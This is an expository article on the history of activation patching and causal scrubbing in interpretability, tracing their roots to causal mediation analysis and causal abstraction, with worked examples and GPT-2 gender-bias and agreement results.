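# Activation patching, causal scrubbing and their precedents in causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction

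## The two research communities and what counts as a rediscovery

Activation patching and causal scrubbing are methods for testing what the parts of a neural network do. In both, a researcher runs the network on some input, replaces a few of its internal values with values from another run, and measures how much the output changes. Alignment researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend, made both methods well known in 2022 and 2023, but much of the thinking behind them was older. Causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics and epidemiology, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. Academic researchers had applied both of these older ideas to language models by 2020.

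The question of how far the later methods repeat the earlier ones became a practical one on 3 December 2022, with Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. This post by an AI safety organisation on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum presented an algorithm for checking explanations of a network's behaviour. A reader commented that it seemed "very similar" to recent work from Stanford, and someone replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm". The Stanford group had by then been publishing on the subject for two years. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists a 2020 paper on how language models handle inferences with negation, and papers from 2021 and 2022 that worked out the theory. Both comments can be true, since two algorithms may use the same operation for different purposes.

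### Networks as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A computational graph is a diagram of those steps, with nodes for the computations and edges showing which ones feed into which. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes for a particular input. The weights are numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input.

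Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Redwood Research's post later relied on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, an attention layer, has several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another. In each head, one set of weights determines which positions it reads from, and another determines what it copies. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons.

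Heads and MLP layers do not hand their results straight to the next layer. Each adds its output to a running total at its position, the residual stream, so that at any depth

residual stream = token's initial vector + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers.

Because the total is a sum, every component has an edge from every component in earlier layers. A researcher can also replace one head's term with the term that head produced on another sentence, and leave every other term unchanged.

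Researchers must choose how finely to draw the graph, because the network does not determine it. A node can be one neuron, one head or a whole layer. Redwood Research used a graph of only five computations to represent a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of unit as the field's central problem. Researchers can easily go through neurons one at a time, but *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible groupings, and the features that people can recognise often lie along directions that mix many neurons.

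A computational graph can easily be treated as a causal model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one function per variable, called a mechanism, that sets its value from the values of the others. If no variable depends on itself through other variables, the model has exactly one solution for each input. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

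A simple causal model has an input *x*, an intermediate variable *z* = 2*x* and an output *y* = *x* + *z*. On input 3, *z* is 6 and *y* is 9. On input 5, *z* is 10 and *y* is 15. If we run input 3 again but hold *z* at 10, *y* is 13. This is an intervention, and because the 10 came from another run, it is also a simple example of activation patching. In a transformer, the variables are activations and the mechanisms are the operations that the weights define. The same input always yields the same probabilities, and the only random step is the later one in which a program samples a token from them.

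A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns what drug B would have done to that patient at that moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that language models don't pose this problem, because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention and compare the outputs. Geiger and colleagues draw the same contrast with weather, brains and economies, which no one can measure and manipulate "with perfect precision and accuracy".

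Exact access to a network does not by itself explain how it works, though. In one sense, as Geiger and colleagues observe, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they can read its weights and functions. They lack a shorter account that a person can follow and that is still true of the network. And although they can carry out any intervention, they still have to work out which one tests a given claim. Setting a head's output to zero and setting it to its value on another sentence are both exact operations, but they can lead to different conclusions about whether the head matters.

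### Two communities, 2016 to 2022

Mueller and colleagues start their history of neural network interpretability in 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation algorithm and then inspected a small trained network weight by weight to see what rule it had learned. Networks later became too large to inspect this way. By the early 2010s, most interpretability work on large networks was correlational, such as pictures of what a unit responds to or maps of the pixels that most influenced a classification.

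The natural language processing (NLP) interpretability community consists of academic researchers who study language models and publish mainly at computational linguistics venues. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the community's focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models back to 2016, when the models were mostly recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers. The community's workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

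In these years researchers often used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to test whether they can recover, say, the grammatical structure of a sentence. But a probe can recover information that the model never uses. Mueller and colleagues think this weakness probably pushed researchers towards interventions, and they see the first hints of the change in 2017 and 2018. One group used the gradients of a probe to alter a language model's activations, and others forced single neurons on or off. So the NLP community had already argued at length about correlation and causation before the other community began studying language models.

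The other community, mechanistic interpretability, began in computer vision. Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. They tried to work out from the weights what the neurons of an image classifier compute. Chris Olah has explained that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency methods, the pixel maps that then dominated interpretability in vision. Machine learning research at the time was largely about vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. They judge that the approach was new and important in that setting.

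Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in December 2021 Elhage and colleagues applied the programme to small transformer language models. They compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and wrote that no project comparable to the Circuits thread yet existed for language models. They did not claim that their individual points were new, and acknowledged that many of them already appeared in other papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split between the two communities to this move into language, because the goals and methods continued those of an existing field that the newcomers did not engage with.

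Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models might pose an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, became a main way into the field from 2021. Until mid-2023, the community shared most of its work on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against formal publication, saying it would speed up dangerous capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. Many NLP researchers did not know that the community was growing. Popular guides for newcomers often started their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a person could enter the field by the normal route and see little of the NLP community's work since 2016.

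The word "mechanistic" obscures the division because it has several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical senses and two cultural ones. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it explains a network's behaviour through causal mechanisms among its intermediate representations; in the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all AI interpretability. The technical and cultural senses don't always match. The 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues is a causal study of neurons and attention heads, so it is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, but its authors belonged to the NLP community. Sparse autoencoders, which find features in activations, are correlational by Mueller and colleagues' classification,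 but the mechanistic community took them up eagerly from 2023.

Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by how its lead authors entered the field. This helps establish who was likely to have read what, but not whether two methods are the same. Their history is also told from one side, since it appeared at BlackboxNLP itself, although they thank Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, for discussion. The two groups were not completely separate either. The acknowledgements of Redwood Research's post include Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley.

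### Four relations between a later work and an earlier one

Scientists often make similar discoveries independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) wrote of thousands of recorded cases, some almost simultaneous and others years apart, with the later scientist unaware of the earlier one. Two sociologists had listed about 150 of them by 1922. Merton endorsed the explanation that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are studying the same problem. Those conditions held for patching. By 2022 both communities were studying the same public model, GPT-2, and wanted to know what its parts did, and anyone could overwrite its activations. Similarity between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other.

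"Rediscovery" is too loose a word for what may have happened. A later work can stand to an earlier one in at least these relations:

| Relation | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | The later authors reached the idea without knowing of the earlier work | Notes, drafts or code that predate any contact with it; the authors' own statements; no trace of it in their previous papers and discussions |
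| Reuse whose original source has dropped out of the citations | The idea reached the later authors through intermediate works, and they cite those or nobody | A chain of works leading back to the original, with later reference lists that stop short of it |
| Known prior work left uncited | The later authors knew the earlier work before they published and did not mention it | A dated sign of that knowledge, such as a citation in an earlier paper of theirs, a message or an admission |
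| A new method built from an old operation | The later work puts an existing step inside a procedure that does something earlier procedures did not | A comparison of the procedures step by step, ideally with a case where they give different results |

Reference lists are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to over-read, because they record only the part of their reading that authors chose to cite. A missing citation is equally consistent with authors inventing the idea independently, forgetting where they found it, or knowing the earlier work and not mentioning it. A citation shows that they knew of the earlier paper, but they may have found it after finishing their own. Authors can also edit forum posts after publication, so a link in a post today may not have been in the original version.

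Dates need similar care, because publication years can make nearly contemporary texts look years apart. The *Causal Abstraction* paper by Geiger and colleagues is dated 2025, but the journal received it in January 2023, a month after Redwood Research's post.

Sources can drop out of the citations when authors cite the recent paper from which they learned a technique and later authors cite them in turn. Sociologists of science call the extreme case, in which an idea becomes so familiar that nobody names its source, obliteration by incorporation. Something similar tends to happen in fast-moving fields. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined the references of about 300,000 papers in 15 fields and found that the average age of references in the AI subfields fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. They attribute this to the pace at which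 these fields produce new results, not to a failing peculiar to NLP. *Citation Amnesia* (2024), which compares 20 fields, notes that Nguyen and Eger's data show no such shift in mathematics or physics. The preference for recent work could help explain why a paper on patching omits the statistical literature of 1992 or 2001, but it does much less to explain why work from 2020 or 2021 was omitted in December 2022.

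Acknowledgements and authors' statements are more direct evidence of what people knew. Redwood Research's post says that a project on how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence "strongly inspired" causal scrubbing. This is good evidence of that project's influence, but it doesn't rule out others, because authors thank the people they remember talking to. Statements made after the event depend on the speaker's memory and interests. They deserve more weight when they predate any complaint or go against the speaker's interests. It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts, since one of the post's eight authors may have read a paper that the other seven had never heard of. Even proof that authors knew of earlier work and didn't cite it doesn't establish their motive, since they may have thought the work too distant to mention.

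Whether a method is new doesn't depend on what its authors knew. A team can build a new algorithm on an old operation, whether it reinvented that operation independently or took it from a paper it didn't cite. Different parts of a method can also have different histories, so each part needs its own search for predecessors. One part might be copying an activation from one run to another, and another might be the rule that determines which activations to copy and from which inputs.

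## Causal mediation analysis and its first use on language models, 1992 to 2021

A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may have its own effect on the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery directly or through the aspirin intake, which statisticians call a mediator. If the manufacturer finds a way to prevent the headaches, patients will take less aspirin. The manufacturer can't predict from the original trial how well these patients will do, because the trial measured the combined effect of both routes.

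The two routes can also work against each other. In an older example that Pearl repeats, researchers suspect a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. A simple comparison of women who take the pill with women who don't could hide a harmful direct effect.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

To separate the routes we need a notation for things that didn't happen. Let *x* = 1 stand for taking the drug and *x* = 0 for not taking it. Y(*x*) is a patient's outcome under *x*, Z(*x*) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take under *x*, and Y(*x*, *z*) is the outcome if someone sets both the drug and the aspirin. These are counterfactual quantities, since for any one patient at most some of them ever come true. We can also nest them. Y(1, Z(0)) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin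 as they would have taken without it. With E for the average over patients, the definitions are:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take.

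*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the direct effect in this form and called it the pure direct effect. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) recounts that Pearl cited the 1992 paper, adopted its definition and renamed the effect the natural direct effect.

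Pearl chose "natural" to contrast with "controlled". For a controlled direct effect, the researcher gives every patient the same fixed dose of aspirin, whereas for a natural direct effect each patient keeps the dose they would take without the drug. The two effects differ for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug they take no aspirin, but their controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding a variable constant cannot switch off the direct route. Before 2001, Pearl had thought the term "indirect effect" had no operational meaning.

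### Why these effects are hard to measure in people

In an ordinary trial, researchers observe either Y(0) and Z(0) or Y(1) and Z(1) for each patient, but never Y(1, Z(0)). Even if doctors could control how much aspirin a treated patient takes, they wouldn't know how much the patient would have taken without the treatment.

Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that statistical adjustment for the mediator, the most common method at the time, can give biased answers. If the treatment and the mediator never interact, a trial that randomises both the treatment and a way of blocking the mediator's effect can separate direct from indirect effects. If they do interact, this trial cannot separate the effects either, but researchers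 can still use it to estimate how much of the disease they could prevent by controlling the mediator.

Pearl instead worked out which assumptions would let researchers estimate natural effects from data. Robins and Richardson illustrate the main one with an imaginary trial that assigns people at random to keep smoking (*x* = 1) or to stop (*x* = 0). The mediator is high blood pressure after one month, and the outcome is a heart attack within three months. In the simplest case the missing term is

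E[Y(1, Z(0))] = Σ_z E[Y | *x* = 1, *z*] · P(*z* | *x* = 0).

We average the heart-attack rates among smokers at each level of blood pressure, weighting each rate by how common that level is among people who stopped. This is valid only if a person's heart-attack outcome as a smoker with a given blood pressure is statistically independent of the blood pressure they would have after stopping. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this independence. An unmeasured trait that raises both blood pressure and heart-attack risk would violate it. A common cause of both that smoking affects would generally violate it too, even if it were measured.

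Nobody can smoke and abstain at the same time, so no experiment on these three variables can refute the assumption. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the assumption is false and the estimated direct effect is wrong, even though every prediction that such experiments could check is right. Some statisticians consider a theory with such untestable predictions unscientific. Pearl replied with a scenario in which a randomised experiment does measure the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson found that this scenario depends on extra variables, which split the treatment into parts that act by different routes. Pearl later argued in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that the conditions researchers usually cite are stricter than necessary.

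Almost none of this difficulty carries over to neural networks. A researcher can obtain the natural indirect effect of any component in a few steps:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on the changed input and store the component's activation.
3. Run the original input again, overwrite the component with the stored activation, and let all later layers recompute.
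4. Compare the outputs of the first and third runs.

To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the model on the changed input and overwrites the component's activation with its value from the original input. The result for a given pair of inputs is exact and requires no independence assumption. It remains uncertain how far an average over the chosen inputs holds for others.

The four steps are also a description of activation patching.

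### A worked example

An example network takes an input *x* that is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units, A and B, both copy the input, and its output is Y = A + B + 2AB. We want to know how much of the effect of changing *x* from 0 to 1 passes through A.

| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| *x* = 1, with A held at its value from *x* = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* = 0, with A set to its value from *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

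The total effect is 4, the natural direct effect is 1 and the natural indirect effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects together account for only half of the total. The other 2 comes from the term 2AB, which contributes nothing unless both units are on, and neither of the two mixed runs turns both on. Statisticians call this interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a general formula for the part that involves the mediator:

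Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0)) + Y(0, Z(0)) = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

Interaction between a treatment and a mediator can account for the treatment's whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

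The change can also be reversed, going from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0, with a starting output of 4. If A alone takes its value from *x* = 0, the output falls to 1, so the indirect effect of the reverse change is −3. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect, and here 1 − (−3) = 4. In a linear model, the reverse indirect effect has the same size as the forward one and the opposite sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In nonlinear models they generally don't. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the forward effect the "pure" natural indirect effect and the reverse effect, with its sign flipped, the "total" natural indirect effect. For unit A they are 1 and 3.

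Copying A from the *x* = 1 run into the *x* = 0 run therefore gives an effect of 1, while copying it in the other direction gives an effect of 3. Both results are correct, because the first measures what A does when B is off and the second measures what it does when B is on. A real network has thousands of units in place of B, and in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) find that even a single component's natural indirect effect includes interaction effects.

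Pearl's paper also covers effects along a single path. Suppose X affects Z, both affect W, and both Z and W affect Y. We can't isolate the effect along X → Z → W → Y by holding Z or W constant, because both have to vary. Pearl instead gave different equations different values of the same variable. The equation for W receives the new Z but the old X, and the equation for Y receives the new W but the old Z. Path patching, which restricts activation patching to chosen connections between components, follows the same logic. Pearl defined the general case in 2001 for any set of paths in a causal graph.

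### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this framework to language models in April 2020. They argued that existing methods were incomplete because probes examined only a model's internals, while tests of its predictions examined only its behaviour. Zhao and Hastie had already applied mediation analysis to machine learning models in 2019, but only to simple ones, and they had measured total and controlled direct effects rather than the natural effects needed to study an internal component. Vig and colleagues took the definitions of natural effects from Pearl and also cited Robins and Greenland.

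As their test case they chose gender stereotypes about professions. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 is more likely to continue with "she" than with "he". Their measure of bias is the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word),

which is p(he) / p(she) for the nurse. A model with no preference would score 1. The intervention replaces the profession with a word whose gender is explicit and runs against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". Effects are proportional changes in y:

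- TE = average of y(changed prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1
- NIE = average of y(original prompt, mediator from the changed prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

In their illustration, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so y is about 0.14. After "The man said that" the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

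They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts for studying neurons. They used "neuron" to mean one entry in the vector that a layer produces for a word, not a unit inside an MLP layer. They intervened on single neurons and on groups of neurons at the position of the profession word.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is the head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. They therefore changed where a head attends but not the content at those positions, whereas patching a head's output replaces both.

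The main models were five sizes of GPT-2, which were current in 2020 and are tiny by the standards of 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Total effect, professions | Sum of separate neuron effects, professions | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 0.12 | – | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Distilled | 82 million | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
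| Small | 117 million | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 345 million | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Large | 774 million | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The network with random weights shows almost no effect, so the bias comes from training, not the architecture. Vig and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more biased. The two pronoun datasets, Winobias and Winogender, mostly support this, but on the professions data only the XL model stands out, and the large model scores lowest of the five. The researchers also calculated the Winobias and Winogender figures after dropping every example with a negative total effect and the bottom quarter of the rest. Without this filter, the Winobias effect falls from 0.25 to about 0.12 for GPT-2 small and from 1.05 to 0.66 for the XL model, but the trend with size remains.

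The bias passed through few components. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. One of these six attended directly to the person the stereotype suggests, and Vig had identified the same head a year earlier, by visual inspection, as one that links pronouns to nouns. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect when the researchers added them to the selected group.

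Heads and neurons differed in how their effects combined. The heads' separate effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect in every model, so the heads seemed to work largely independently. The neurons' joint effect was much larger than the sum of their separate effects (112.3 against 4.0 in GPT-2 small). Vig and colleagues called this synergy. The A and B example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with separate effects of 1 each and a joint effect of 4.

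Some of that gap probably arises because they measured effects as proportional changes, which compound. If two neurons each raised y tenfold, regardless of what the other did, each would have an effect of 9 and the pair an effect of 99. On a logarithmic scale, the same neurons would show no interaction. Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other measures and found broadly the same patterns, but the results they published from this check cover only the size of total effects and the location of indirect ones. The sparsity finding is therefore better supported than the synergy finding.

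They also found that for attention heads the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. They explain in an appendix that this happens when changing the mediator has the same effect whether the rest of the input is original or changed. Unit A doesn't meet this condition, because its two effects are 1 and 3. They plotted the two effects against each other for every head and every Winobias example, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the condition held approximately. This result may not extend to other cases, because most of these effects were small, and small changes tend to add up even in nonlinear systems.

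Only some of the results held in other models. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text word by word, the effects in attention heads were again sparse and roughly additive. BERT and its relatives fill in masked words, so the researchers needed a method for scoring a two-word continuation. They tried six, and whether BERT's effects looked sparse depended on the method. Neuron effects were concentrated in the earliest layers only in the GPT-2 family.

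A shorter version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), covered only the sparsity results and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It was a spotlight presentation on 8 December 2020, almost exactly two years before Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing. The work was therefore easy to find outside computational linguistics, though that doesn't show who in the other community had read it.

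Vig and colleagues described their method as intervening on a mediator. Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction, later called it activation patching. Geiger's lecture *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows Vig and colleagues' diagrams under the heading "Causal Mediation via Activation Patching", followed by causal tracing, the 2022 variant that adds noise to the input. The label is accurate for the neuron experiments, which followed the four steps above. Vig and colleagues also identified path-specific effects as a promising next step.

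### Subject-verb agreement

A year later, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to grammar. Three of its six authors had worked on the gender-bias paper, and a fourth, Aaron Mueller, later led the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*.

They asked how a model chooses between "confuses" and "confuse" after "The athlete", and whether it chooses the same way when other words come between subject and verb. They wrote prompts with six sentence structures and sampled 300 for each. In two structures, the verb directly follows its subject. The others put one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase ("The mother behind the cars approves") or a relative clause between them. They measured the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and their intervention switched the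 subject between singular and plural.

When the subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. This comparison needs some care. Switching the subject between singular and plural makes the wrong verb form correct, so the total effect is the product of the right-to-wrong probability ratios for the two sentences, minus 1. A model that gave the right form 40 times the probability of the wrong one in both sentences would score 1,599. Still, a strong effect is to be expected, because the model learned to predict grammatical text. Larger models did not score consistently higher on agreement. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, to the authors' surprise, while phrases containing another noun lowered it.

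The indirect effects of neurons followed two patterns across the layers. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing towards the top of the network. If even one word came between them, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the two words are adjacent. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns and XLNet only one. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on where the effects occur, not on what the neurons compute. For example, XLNet's single pattern suggested one mechanism for all structures, which should mean that the same neurons matter in every structure, but its most important neurons overlapped less between structures than those of the other two models.

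Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer of GPT-2 medium and compared these sets between structures. In layer 21 of 24, structures that a linguist would call similar tended to share more neurons. Attention heads gave no consistent results, and they left joint interventions on groups of heads and neurons to future work. More recently, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the result in its title, while *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of attention heads between constructions as largely unexplored.

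## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions, 2016 to 2022

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a neuron or an attention head, but it does not show what that component computes. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, had to infer GPT-2's two agreement mechanisms from the layers in which the effects appeared. To test a claim such as "this vector records whether the subject is plural", a researcher needs a definition of what makes a short description of a network causally correct. That definition came from a small literature on causal models, which was mostly about other systems, such as brains and elections.

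### When a simple model is true of a detailed one

A political scientist can explain an election through individual voters or through groups of voters, such as Midwestern blue-collar workers. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, used this example to ask when the coarser explanation is faithful to the finer one. Researchers usually build the coarser model by merging many small variables into a larger one. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona studied such mergers in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016. Some mergers destroy causal information. If a model replaces X, Y and Z with their sum, the settings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) become the same state. If those settings lead to different outcomes, knowing that the sum is 1 isn't enough to predict the outcome.

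Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), looked for a general test of whether two causal models are consistent descriptions of one system. Their answer, the exact transformation, needs two translations. The first, τ (tau), turns a state of the detailed model L into a state of the simple model H. The second, ω (omega), turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. For models without randomness, H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention *i* that the researcher allows,

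τ(Solve(L with *i*)) = Solve(H with ω(*i*)),

where Solve stands for the values that all of a model's variables take. In words, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the simple model. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote the condition for probability distributions over states. It covers mergers, but also models that leave some variables out and models that replace a process unfolding over time with its final equilibrium.

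Beckers and Halpern illustrate the condition with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the simple one has only the three group totals and the winner. Running an advertisement in the detailed model and then adding up the votes gives the same distribution of results as running it in the simple model. The match depends on which interventions we allow, because it is unclear what change to the simple model would correspond to forcing voter 3 to vote yes.

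Beckers and Halpern nevertheless thought that the definition of an exact transformation was too permissive, partly because it compares only probabilities. Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two things is true: a switch is up, or a hidden fair coin has landed heads. In a second model, the lamp is lit whenever the coin lands heads, and the switch does nothing. Whatever position the switch is set to, the lamp is lit half the time in both models, so each is an exact transformation of the other. Yet on any particular toss, flipping the switch would change the lamp only in the first model. Rubenstein and colleagues had set such counterfactual questions aside. Beckers and Halpern first tightened the definition by requiring the match to hold whatever the probabilities of the hidden factors. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) instead avoids the objection by making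 the consistency of interventions independent of the probabilities.

Beckers and Halpern also objected that a researcher could choose ω separately from τ, and so hide differences between the interventions possible at each level. In their stricter definitions, τ determines ω. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also requires the researcher to sort L's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of H, with an optional leftover group that H ignores. The value of each high-level variable then depends only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expected this version to be the most useful in practice. It suits neural networks well because a group can be a whole vector of neurons and H can have far fewer connections than the network. Networks are also deterministic, so the probabilities are not needed.

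In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues trace the idea behind constructive abstraction back at least to work by Simon and Ando in 1961. They also describe abstract interpretation, a 1977 technique for analysing computer programs, as a special case.

### Turning the definition into an experiment

An algorithm can serve as the simple model H, because each of its variables has a rule that sets its value from the others. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, credit this insight to a 2017 paper by the philosopher Thomas Icard. This insight makes "the network follows this algorithm" a claim about causal abstraction.

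To test such a claim directly, a researcher would set a network's activations to the code for "true" or "plural" and see what follows. But nobody knows the code in advance. The interchange intervention gets round this by borrowing an activation from an input on which the algorithm's variable has the desired value:

1. Align each intermediate variable of the algorithm with a place in the network.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
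3. Copy the activation at the aligned place from the source run into the base run.
4. Do the same in the algorithm, so that the variable takes its source value and everything else comes from the base.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for other pairs of inputs.

An interchange intervention performs the same operations on the network as the neuron experiments of Vig and colleagues, but it also makes a parallel change to the algorithm, which yields a prediction. It tests whether the network's output changed to the predicted answer, whereas Vig and colleagues measured how much the output changed.

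One example is a small network that takes three numbers and has three hidden nodes, A, B and C, which feed an output node D. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first input exceeds 3, B tests whether the second does, and D outputs "A or B". C reads the third input, which should not affect the output. The high-level model therefore has variables for A, B and D but none for C.

Take (1, 0, 7) as the base and (8, 0, 4) as the source. On the base, neither of the first two inputs exceeds 3, so the output is false. On the source, the first input is 8, so A is true and the output is true. The high-level model makes these predictions for the base run after each swap:

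| Activation copied from the source | A | B | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | false | false | false |
| A | true | false | true |
| B | false | false | false |
| A and B | true | false | true |
| C | false | false | false |

Swapping A should flip the output from false to true. If the network's output does flip, this pair supports the alignment. If it stays false, the node does not play the role of A for this pair, regardless of what information a probe could find in it. C, in the last row, belongs to the leftover group, so the formal condition does not require swapping it by itself. A researcher can still swap it and check that nothing changes. The other swaps also test C indirectly, because the predictions have to hold for bases with every possible third input.

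Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, wrote the test as an equation. For a high-level variable V aligned with a network location *l*, and for every base *b* and source *s*,

H(*b*, with V taken from *s*) = N(*b*, with *l* taken from *s*),
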